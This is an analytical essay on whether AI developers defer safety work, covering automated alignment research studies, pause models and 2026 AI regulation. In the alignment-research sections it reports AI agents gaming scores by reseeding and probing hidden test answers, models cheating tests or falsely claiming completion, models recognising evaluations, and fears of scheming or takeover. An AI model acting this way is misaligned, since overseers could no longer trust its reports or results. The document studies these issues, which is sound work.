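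OpenAI promised its Superalignment team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that the team never got it, citing half a dozen anonymous people familiar with the team's work. They said that the team received far less and that managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later put the team's share at around 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware.

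The pledge was too vague for anyone to say exactly when OpenAI was breaking it. One source told Kahn that the team never learned whether it meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year for four years, or 1 to 2 percent for three years and the rest in the fourth. On the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team almost nothing by 2024 and still been on schedule. The pledge also covered only the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's total compute had since grown eightfold, a fifth of the 2023 amount would have been only 2.5 percent of the new total.

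The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Goldman (2024) cites a Bloomberg report that the team's work would join broader research efforts. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman replied that safety work had to keep pace with each new model. They emphasized testing models under development much more than theories about controlling future ones, which leaves the problem of superintelligence until models come closer to it. In August, Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reported that nearly half of the company's staff working on the safety of human-level AI had left.

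The shortage of compute doesn't look like moral hazard, because the team was working on automating alignment research, and managers who were counting on that automation would have had a good reason to fund it. Kahn's sources pointed to product launches and internal politics instead. Most of them said that the shortage worsened after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in late 2023, which Sutskever had supported, though one said that it had existed from the start. A company can evidently announce a plan for a later rescue without funding the work that the rescue depends on.

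### The argument for waiting

OpenAI kept the plan after the team ended. Lehane wrote in 2026 that the company still wants each generation of AI to help make the next one safer. Its chief scientist, Pachocki, predicts an autonomous AI research intern by late 2026 and a fully automated research system by 2028, according to Lermen. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a 60 percent chance that AI research and development would run without human involvement by the end of 2028. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) examines whether language models, which already contribute to building their successors, could also help to align themselves. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety agenda makes a narrower proposal, in which automated monitors that use little compute check the work of AI systems and pass uncertain cases to more capable monitors.

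None of these companies has concluded from this that people should do less alignment research today. But someone who wanted to argue for postponing a piece of research could start from these plans. The argument needs five premises:

1. Later AI will do the research better or more cheaply than people can now.
2. People will be able to tell whether it has done the research properly.
3. The results will be ready before the systems that need them.
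4. The extra harm risked in the meantime is smaller than the saving.
5. The developer will pay for the research when the time comes.

If all five are true of a piece of work, postponing it is justified deferral. The evidence is much better for some of them than for others.

### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

Two studies from Anthropic in 2026 give the best evidence that AI can do alignment research cheaply. The earlier one, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, concerns how to train a system whose answers people cannot reliably judge, a problem they will face if AI comes to know more than they do. The study used a small language model as the teacher and one about eight times larger as the student. The student learns from the teacher's answers, many of which are wrong, and the aim is for it to perform as well as if it had learned from correct ones.

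They measured success by the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

(student's score − teacher's score) / (score with correct answers − teacher's score)

Suppose the teacher is right 60 percent of the time, and the student would be right 80 percent of the time after training on correct answers. A student that reaches 70 percent has recovered half the gap, or 0.5.

The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best result was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 within five days, at a cost of about $18,000. In the example above, that is the difference between 64.6 and 79.4 percent. The comparison favours the agents somewhat, since they worked for 800 hours in total and could invent new methods.

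The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, but another of their methods failed on coding. Wen and colleagues then applied one of the top methods to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, and found an improvement of half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. They suspect they had not found the right way to draw out what the larger model knew, but they also observe that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of particular models and datasets.

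The agents also raised their scores in ways that did not solve the problem. One tactic was to train many versions of a model from different random starting points and keep whichever happened to score best. Another was to work out the correct answers to the hidden test by changing a single answer, resubmitting the whole set and checking whether the score went up. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the researchers tried to block them.

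### Ten faults with public tests

In August 2026, Chen and colleagues published the study of ten known alignment faults introduced in the first section. For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate system scored the result, and the agents shared what they learned before trying again.

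The score on each test was the share of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect result that the method closed. A model that rose from 0.60 to 0.80 therefore scored 0.5. Each fault had three to five tests, and the researchers combined the scores using a geometric mean (the nth root of the product of n scores). A method that made no difference on one test scored zero overall, even if it did well on the others, so the agents could not succeed by overfitting one test.

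According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap across the ten faults. For every fault, the best method beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. The best method also did better in almost all conversations in which another AI tried to provoke the fault.

The 28 researchers who competed with the agents had worked on technical AI safety for two and a half years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the faults. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On three of the seven, no human idea both scored above zero and passed a check that the model had kept its general abilities. An agent cost about $4 an hour, against $150 for a researcher. However, the researchers could not revise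 their ideas after seeing how they performed, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so included some luck. Chen and colleagues take the results as support for a division of labour in which people choose or build the tests, agents search for promising methods and people refine them.

The check on general abilities used such a small test that a method could fail only if the model's score dropped by more than roughly 11 to 13 points. All ten winning methods made the model worse at following instructions, and for five faults the drop was between 9.5 and 12 points. Some of these methods may therefore make a model safer but noticeably worse at its job.

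A monitor flagged only 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating, most of them because an agent had rerun the same method to get a higher score by chance. None of the flagged methods were included in the reported results. But Chen and colleagues warn that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

The last part of the study comes closest to the plan of using one generation of AI to align the next. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data to correct all ten faults in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65 percent on an automated audit, compared with 72 percent for the released version, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training. The best attempt used only about 2,400 examples. However, the early version had already received some alignment training, and the researchers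 did not test whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

There is good evidence, then, that AI can cheaply find fixes for faults that people can already measure. But the agents relied on earlier human work for methods as well as tests. When they tried to stop models flattering users, 98 percent of their methods followed an approach that researchers had published in 2023. In a run without the initial review of earlier research, their best score on that fault was 20.7 percent instead of 29.4. This was a single run, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, it suggests that if researchers in 2023 had left the problem to future AI, the AI would have had less to build on.

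### Work that nobody can check reliably

People have no reliable way to score much of alignment research. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that automated research could produce a convincing but badly mistaken case for deploying a dangerous model, even if no AI were trying to sabotage the work.

The concern is tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Experts can agree on whether a mathematical proof is correct, but they have no such standard for deciding whether a model that behaved honestly in a hundred experiments would also do so when it had a real chance to do serious damage. Nobody can safely test this directly, so researchers have to judge how closely the experiments resemble the real situation.

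In one plan for leaving alignment research to future AI, AI agents and people estimate the probability that the next model is scheming, meaning that it is pursuing a hidden goal. If the probability is low enough, the developer deploys that model, which then helps to assess its own successor. In most sciences, later results would expose a mistaken estimate, but here the developer might discover the mistake only after deploying a misaligned model.

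The estimate can be wrong even if every study behind it is sound. Suppose ten studies suggest a model is safe, and each has a 20 percent chance of being misleading. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are misleading is about one in ten million. But if all ten share an assumption that has a 10 percent chance of being false, and would all be misleading if it were false, that chance is at least 10 percent. People can allow only for the shared assumptions they have found, and Bowkis and colleagues expect some to remain hidden.

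Human researchers make these mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI mistakes to be harder to catch. Developers train agents to produce work that people approve of, so the remaining errors will tend to be ones that people miss. Copies of the same model are likely to share blind spots. Agents may also make mistakes that reviewers would not think to look for, such as using a file name that reveals to the model that it is being tested for scheming. Some current models already behave badly on impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 percent of cases.

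Those failures are relatively easy to detect, but nobody has measured whether AI's alignment research contains more hidden errors than people's. Wen and colleagues found that checking their agents' ideas took far less time than inventing them would have, but their agents' work came with a score. Bowkis and colleagues do not conclude that automation is hopeless, but they want researchers to find out whether skills that agents learn on easily checked tasks carry over to harder ones, and whether people can break the hard tasks into parts that they can judge. Both questions are open and need work before anyone hands the research over.

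### Which research people can hand over

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. The easiest kind to hand over to AI is what he calls "number-go-up" research, which people judge mainly by whether a measurement improved. In normal science, people judge experiments, predictions and mathematics by methods with a good track record. In conceptual research, experiments and formal methods settle little, so people have to judge the work by thinking about it, as they do in philosophy.

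Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating alignment research that resembles normal science, and expects this to help with other kinds of alignment research. Automated researchers could, for example, run a huge number of experiments on how to detect scheming or how well people can judge an AI's work with AI help. Carlsmith also argues that an AI that safely does alignment research as well as the best human experts should be no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence. So if people could build an aligned superintelligence on their own, they could also build the automated researcher and get its help.

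Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, distinguishes empirical research, conceptual research and direct work, which is the engineering that makes a particular system more aligned, such as auditing its training data. Cotton-Barratt counts designing tests and measures as conceptual research, even though the people who run experiments often do it today. By this division, the Anthropic agents automated empirical research, after people had done the conceptual work of deciding what to measure.

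The division also suggests that a developer could reasonably leave the search for training methods until next year, but should assign its people to developing better measures of alignment now. AI that can automate capability research will probably be able to run alignment experiments as well, so Cotton-Barratt sees little need to hurry that kind of automation. If it arrives first, better measures become more valuable, because agents given poor ones could raise every score and leave the model less aligned than if its developer had followed its best guess about how to train it.

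### Whether the results would arrive in time

Alignment research can become much faster and still come too late if capability research speeds up more. Suppose a more dangerous model and the alignment research for it each take 12 months. If automation makes capability research six times as fast and alignment research three times as fast, the model will be ready in two months and the alignment research in four.

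Lermen expects such an imbalance because capability research has much better measures than alignment research. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability, the strongest models scored around 20 percent when it appeared in 2024, and several scored above 85 percent by early 2026. Good intentions are easier for a model to fake than a working program, and a model may behave well only because it recognises a test. Researchers who examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos Preview found signs in 29 percent of transcripts that it recognised it was being tested, although it mentioned this in only about 1 percent.

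Chen and colleagues raise a related worry about their own method. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because testing each one took only about half an hour of training, but some serious faults may appear only when an AI works on a task for days, and testing a fix for those would take far longer.

Carlsmith offers some reassurance by pointing out that capability researchers also have to check work that is hard to judge. This could slow them down too, and companies have a commercial reason to solve the problem. But they might solve it only after capability research has moved far ahead. Developers can slow capability research to give alignment research time to catch up, though they may fall behind competitors.

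### When it pays to pause later

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan models the trade-off between doing safety research early and waiting until AI can do it better. A lab starts with AI that can fully automate software engineering and advances to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything, which takes 18 months at full speed. The lab can stop development once, for 12 months, and use its capability research compute for safety research instead. Gan asks when the lab should stop.

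The model adds up the danger of losing control of the AI into a total H, and the probability of catastrophe is

1 − exp(−H)

At full speed, H is about 1.386, which gives a probability of 75 percent. A month's pause lowers H by about

mA − w

where m is the fraction of later danger that a month of research removes, A is the danger still ahead, and w is the danger of keeping the current model running for that month. At the start, with the lab's usual share of compute in safety research, this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. As the lab advances, less danger lies ahead and the current model becomes more dangerous, so a pause is worth less. From about month 16, pausing at this level of research does more harm than good.

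This favours pausing immediately, but Gan then considers two reasons to delay the pause. Stronger models could make safety research more productive, and what researchers learn from early models might not apply fully to later ones.

| Productivity of safety research at the end | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best month to start the pause | Fall in risk if it starts at once | Fall in risk at the best time |
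|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Same as at the start | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

Better research tools alone do not justify waiting. In this scenario, capability rises slowly at first, then covers the upper half of its range in the last three months. Gan's formulas imply that by month 9 safety research would be only about a fifth more productive than at the start. Knowledge gained at the start would also protect everything that followed. Waiting makes a noticeable difference only when research becomes more productive and early knowledge fades, and even then it lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 30 to 27 percent.

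It is uncertain whether alignment knowledge fades this quickly. A 2023 method for reducing flattery was still useful to Anthropic's agents three years later, and the agents' own fixes worked on somewhat larger models. But the weak-to-strong method that Wen and colleagues tried on Claude Sonnet 4 made no clear difference. General approaches may last longer than tricks that suit one model. If so, a developer has more reason to postpone work on the tricks.

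Gan's numbers are assumptions rather than estimates. The 18 months, the 75 percent and the judgement that strict regulation would lower the risk to about 40 percent all come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that has proposed ways to slow AI development. Gan treated that regulation as a 12-month pause at the start and calculated that each month of safety research would have to cut later danger by 8.3 percent to lower the risk that much. Gan also assumed that compute doubles every six months, that the lab normally gives 5 percent of it to safety research, and that half of the usual growth in safety knowledge needs no dedicated compute. Other forecasters put the risk of catastrophe far lower, and using their figures would change how much the pause achieves but not the best time to pause.

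Every row in the table compares one pause with another. Whichever month the lab chooses, it continues its usual safety research before and after the pause. Gan's result therefore does not support stopping safety research until better AI arrives, even if both conditions for waiting are met.

### What developers spend now

Waiting also depends on the developer keeping its promise to put resources into safety later. OpenAI reportedly failed to give its Superalignment team the promised compute in the first year, which suggests that such promises may not be kept. The temptation to break them could grow once AI can do research by itself, because a chip that can run an automated alignment researcher can also run an automated capability researcher. Each hour of safety work would then mean giving up more progress than it does today. Carlsmith lists too little compute, money, staff and attention from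 leaders among the ways a developer could fail even with an excellent automated researcher.

Current spending figures would help show whether developers are already holding back on safety research, but the public ones measure different things. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites one frontier lab's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73 percent of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. That total includes capability research, so it does not show how much went to safety. The 5 percent for safety in Gan's models is an assumption. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and other leading researchers called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

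The computing power that OpenAI now uses for monitoring is safety effort, but it goes to supervising current models and is weak evidence of how much the company spends on alignment research. The reported 1 to 2 percent for the Superalignment team covers only that team, up to 2024, and leaves out safety work elsewhere in the company. Even an exact figure would be hard to interpret, because some research makes models both safer and more capable, and a company can choose how to label it.

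Developers also put effort into safety when they delay training or release. OpenAI gave up some progress for safety when it paused training for two weeks, and a developer that holds back a model after a failed alignment test also loses sales. Such decisions are evidence that developers do not leave everything to a later rescue. But a developer could hold back a plainly unsafe model and still neglect research whose benefits are years away.

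None of this evidence links a developer's belief in automated alignment research to lower safety effort. Carlsmith mentions complacency as a risk of the idea but does not show that it has happened. Lermen cites research on other kinds of automation, which found that people check a system's work less once it has performed well for a while. That is a good reason to expect less checking after automated research arrives, but it does not show that companies make less effort beforehand because they expect it.

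A company's staffing decisions could be a better test for moral hazard. Wen and colleagues want agents to take over well-specified problems so that people can spend more time on vaguer and riskier ones. If a company that believes in automated research moves staff from fixing measurable faults to designing better measures, it is postponing only the work that AI seems likely to do well. If it cuts both kinds of work, and competitors that expect less from automation do not, moral hazard is a more likely explanation.

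## Waiting for regulators to set the rules

A developer that puts off safety work may also be counting on a regulator. Regulators make companies take precautions and rarely repair harm themselves, and the waiting developer may be one of those companies. Expecting regulation can therefore lower or raise safety effort, depending on whom the rules will bind and what the developer can do about them beforehand.

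Developers may relax because the rules may assign the work to somebody else, or because nobody knows yet what the rules will require. Suppose a developer could build an incident-reporting system for 10 today, but there is an even chance that next year's law will require changes costing another 6. Building now costs 13 on average, while waiting until the law is clear costs 10. By the test in the first section, waiting is justified deferral if the extra harm risked in the meantime, including harm to outsiders, is valued at less than 3.

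A company can also work harder on safety because it expects a law. It may hope to make the law seem unnecessary, or to set an example that legislators will copy.

### Doing enough to keep a law away

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) analyses companies that restrain themselves to forestall regulation. Campaigning for a law takes time and money, so people may not bother if companies have already dealt with much of the problem.

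In a simple example, an industry can cut its pollution by up to 10 units. Each unit cut is worth 1 to local residents, and cutting x units costs the industry x²/4. Residents can win a law requiring the full 10 by running a campaign that costs them 5. If the industry does nothing, the campaign is worth 10 − 5 = 5 to residents, so they run it and the industry has to spend 25. But if the industry voluntarily cuts 5 units, a campaign would gain residents only another 5, which is no more than it costs, so they have no reason to run it and the industry avoids the law by spending 6.25. Residents are as well off as they would have been with the law, because they save the cost of the campaign, but pollution falls only half as far.

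If residents organise better and a campaign costs them only 3, the industry has to cut 7 units to prevent the law. A stronger threat of regulation therefore increases voluntary effort, up to the point where preventing the law costs almost as much as obeying it.

Maxwell and colleagues tested this theory on releases of toxic chemicals in US states, using membership of conservation groups as a sign of how strong the threat of regulation was. Releases fell faster in states with more members. This fits the theory, but those states may also have had more customers and employees who cared about pollution, and companies may have been responding to them.

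An AI developer that fears regulation might likewise hire outside auditors early. The audits would add to its safety effort, but if they helped prevent a law, the public could end up less safe than it would have been under that law.

### A rule that lets the developer do less

In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) model an AI product that passes through two companies. A developer builds a general-purpose model, and a specialist then adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. The regulator announces its rules before either company starts.

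Let the developer bring the product to safety b₀ and the specialist raise it to b₁. Safer products earn more, so revenue is 2 for each unit of b₁, and the companies split it equally. Each pays half the square of the safety it adds. Their profits are

developer: b₁ − ½b₀²

specialist: b₁ − ½(b₁ − b₀)²

Each company gains 1 from each additional unit of safety, but the cost of adding a little more rises with the amount it has already added. Each therefore stops after adding 1 unit. Final safety is 2.0, and each company makes 2 − ½ = 1.5.

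Now suppose that the regulator requires the specialist's finished product to reach 1.8, which is below the 2.0 it already reaches. Final safety falls to 1.8, because the developer can now add nothing and still be sure that the specialist will meet the requirement. Doing all the work costs the specialist 1.62 and leaves it a profit of 0.18, so it does the work rather than abandon the product. The developer makes 1.8 without spending anything and is better off than before. Without the rule, the developer could not have relied on the specialist to reach 1.8, because a specialist that started from zero would have stopped at 1.

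This is a perverse case of crowding out, because the specialist's extra work does not make up for what the developer stops doing. It happens with any floor between 1.5 and 2.0. Below 1.5, the developer earns more by doing its share. Above 2.0, the specialist would lose money by doing everything, so the developer has to add just enough to keep it in business. With a floor of 2.42, for example, the developer adds 0.22 and the specialist adds 2.20. The product is then safer than it would be without rules, but the specialist makes no profit.

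Laufer and colleagues prove that a weak floor on the specialist can backfire however the two companies divide the revenue, as long as each gets some. The danger is smaller when the developer's share is small. If the developer received a quarter of the revenue in this example, only floors between 1.75 and 2.0 would backfire.

They also simulated nearly 50,000 games in which the companies chose both the product's performance and its safety. Weak rules still backfired when they applied mainly to the specialist. In an example with one developer and three specialists, a safety floor for the specialists alone made two of the three products less safe.

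### Why companies might ask for rules

Setting a floor for the developer as well stops it from leaving all the safety work to the specialist. If the developer has to add at least 1, the specialist goes back to adding 1 voluntarily, and final safety returns to 2.0. Higher floors for both can make the product safer and both companies richer.

| Minimum for developer | Minimum for finished product | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
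|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 2.0 | 1.500 | 1.500 |
| None | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.800 | 0.180 |
| 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.500 | 1.500 |
| 1.1 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.595 | 1.595 |
| 2.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2.000 | 2.000 |

Rules can raise both companies' profits. Each company pays the full cost of the safety it adds but receives only half of the resulting revenue, so without rules both add too little.

They could try to fix this by agreeing to add 1.1 each. If the developer goes first and keeps its word, the specialist makes 1.595 by keeping its promise and 1.600 by adding only 1. If the specialist breaks its promise, the developer makes 1.495, less than it would have made without an agreement. A developer that foresees this will not add the extra 0.1. The problem is again time inconsistency, and Laufer and colleagues describe regulation as a commitment device that solves it. They suggest that this may be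 why some companies openly ask for regulation. A developer that calls for binding rules may therefore want to do more safety work, if the rules stop its partners from taking advantage.

The model assumes that customers pay more for safety and that a unit of safety is worth the same whoever adds it. But a company that sells medical software may be unable to correct a hidden goal in the underlying AI model, even if it can block some of a chatbot's dangerous answers. Crowding out would then be more harmful than in the example, because the specialist could meet its legal minimum without replacing the work the developer left undone. The model also leaves out outsiders who suffer harm, so even the legal minimums that are best for the two companies may be too low for everyone else.

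### State laws and federal bills

The main American state laws on frontier AI bind developers, so they do not create the arrangement that backfires in the model. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The penalty for a first violation can reach $1 million.

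Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, though that requirement doesn't start until 2028.

These laws mostly require developers to disclose what they do, and don't set a minimum like the 1.8 in the model. Under SB 53, the state can also fine a developer for departing from its own published framework. This makes the developer's promises easier to believe, but gives it a reason to promise less.

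Congress has not passed a comparable law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies, make developers liable for some harm to third parties and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow.

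A developer that waits for such rules could wait too long. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not begin until July 2028. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worried that a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. If he is roughly right, the danger would arrive before most of the rules took effect. A developer that shares his forecast can hardly use the prospect of regulation to justify postponing work on that danger.

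### The White House accord

The federal government has relied on cooperation so far. Under an executive order of June 2026, developers can give national security agencies early access to the models that are best at hacking. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that taking part is voluntary and that the government gained no authority to approve or block a release.

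On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Trump called the one-page document "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). It calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent board oversight.

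The accord set no deadlines for any of this. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that a White House task force then began work and told developers to report incidents. The companies have since agreed on some dates with the task force. By 31 December, each is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have convened an independent board committee to review compliance.

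The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors' work has no deadline, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. A company could therefore meet the timetable by signing a contract in December and still have no finished audit a year later.

How much effort the accord adds depends on the company. Anthropic had committed to outside evaluators earlier in September, so that part of the accord probably changed little there. For a company without an external auditor, hiring one by December is a real step, and government pressure seems to have brought it forward.

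The theory of Maxwell and colleagues suggests that the accord could make a stronger law less likely. Basu says it formalises self-regulation as Washington's response to an alarming series of safety failures. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated the work as finished, while Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start". It mentions future laws or regulations vaguely, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making the framework binding. The accord will have been a step towards regulation if that happens, but if Congress loses interest because companies have promised to police themselves, it will have headed off a stronger law, much as the industry cut 5 units of pollution to avoid cutting 10.

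### What Anthropic does alone and what it asks of others

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's rules for managing the risks of more capable models, is unusually explicit in separating what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry or asks of governments. Earlier versions committed the company to holding back if its safeguards fell short. The 2026 version weakened that commitment, partly on the grounds that a careful developer that stopped alone would leave less careful ones in the lead. Anthropic attributed the change to competition, rather than to the hope that a regulator would do the safety work instead.

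In the September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that developers must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Amodei gives two reasons: AI is now speeding up the development of its own successors, and the incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face could have been catastrophic if the agents had been more capable.

The plan has three steps, which need not happen in strict order:

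1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments seek similar coordination with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone, and asked governments to require its competitors to do the same. The second step requires cooperation from the rest of the industry, and Amodei says some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support. The third step requires cooperation from other countries.

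Amodei also explains why this call did not come sooner. When people proposed a pause in 2023, AI models could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers would have had little to study during it. Researchers can learn much more from today's models. This argument for justified deferral is fairly convincing for research on how AI agents misbehave, but less so for protecting a model's weights from theft, which developers could have worked on without waiting for more capable models.

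Amodei (2026) followed this with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* in November, which outlines a federal law and describes what Anthropic is already doing. The company has begun working with embedded evaluators. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that it also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. The proposals for the industry go further than Anthropic's own measures.

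| Measure | What Anthropic does alone | What Amodei wants for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Has begun giving them employee-like access | A legal duty to give them such access |
| Wait before a new frontier model helps to improve later ones | 14 days, as an experiment | 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could extend |
| Holding models back | Delayed one pretraining run by at least six weeks | Government power to block training, internal use or release |

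An example shows why a developer might do a little alone and ask for a law that requires more. Suppose two equally matched developers are each deciding whether to wait 60 days before using a new model in their research. A developer that waits alone loses ground worth 6, but if both wait, each loses only 1. Each developer's wait also makes an AI disaster less likely, which is worth 3 to each of them. Waiting alone therefore leaves a developer worse off by 6 − 3 = 3, while a law that makes both wait leaves each better off by 3 + 3 − 1 = 5. Both would refuse to wait voluntarily but would support the law. With a 14-day wait, a developer might lose so little ground that it would wait even without a law.

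The same pattern could appear if Anthropic were doing less because it expected a law. In that case, it would still adopt some measures for show and leave the expensive ones until they became compulsory. The table cannot rule this out, because nobody knows whether the company would have chosen a longer wait if it had stopped expecting legislation.

### Asking for a law and shaping it

A company that asks for regulation does not necessarily want it to be strict. In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already in Congress. Anthropic's bill would not have required evaluators to be licensed, and it would have let the government block a model only by showing a court an imminent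 risk of catastrophe. It would also have overridden some state laws, although Anthropic said this wording was imprecise and would be rewritten.

In the November essay, Amodei asks for more on all three points. He wants government agencies, or organisations they license, to run mandatory tests, and he wants the government to be able to block models through a defined administrative process. He thinks federal law should mainly set a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas. Outside criticism may have changed Anthropic's position, or the company may always have intended to revise its draft. Either way, it would help researchers who want to know whether a call for regulation is sincere to read the proposed text as well as the speeches.

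Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, highlights Amodei's view that obeying a new AI law should not protect a company from being sued when it fails to take reasonable care. Such protection could reduce effort. In the first section's model with L = 40 and k = 100, a developer that expects no rescue chooses an effort of 0.40, and it would still do so under a law that required only 0.30. If the law also protected every developer that complied from lawsuits, the developer would gain nothing from effort above 0.30 and would stop there.

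Mowshowitz is more sceptical of what Amodei calls the "race to the top", in which a leading company adopts good practices and its rivals copy them to attract staff and customers. Anthropic asks new hires to tell the companies they turned down which safety practices influenced their choice, and Amodei says those companies then almost always take more interest. But he admits that this works best for the company in the lead, and that leading speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is encouraging its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as better safety practices, which are still far from adequate. If so, Anthropic's example could increase safety effort throughout the industry and still leave people less safe.

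### What a six-week delay is worth

According to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic decided to require better alignment and security before training its next generation of models, although no incident had forced it to stop. It wanted the time, from November to January, mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei calls the training delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

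The AI Futures Project doubts that Anthropic's delay will slow dangerous AI by much. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though this may be slightly too low. The estimate is small mainly because Anthropic has delayed one training run while continuing its research.

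Lifland thinks a wait before new models can help with research would do more. If developers waited 14 days each time throughout the period of rapid progress, AI would fully automate AI research about two weeks later and nearly all office work about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants the law to require, would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and of office work by three and a half to five months. These figures come from an uncertain model, and the estimates for the longer wait generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to an AI model.

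Amodei and Lifland are measuring different things. A six-week delay could make Anthropic lose valuable ground to its rivals and give its security team useful time, even if it barely changes when AI becomes dangerous. The delay is safety effort either way, but how much is harder to say, because a company that keeps improving its methods during the delay may recover some of the lost time when training starts.

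One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished a round of pretraining and was about to spend its computing power on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that the company was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. That would be stronger evidence of extra safety effort, since those researchers cannot improve capabilities at the same time.

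Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about what regulation could achieve. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great and that developers can make AI safe. Lifland supports the proposals for risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown.

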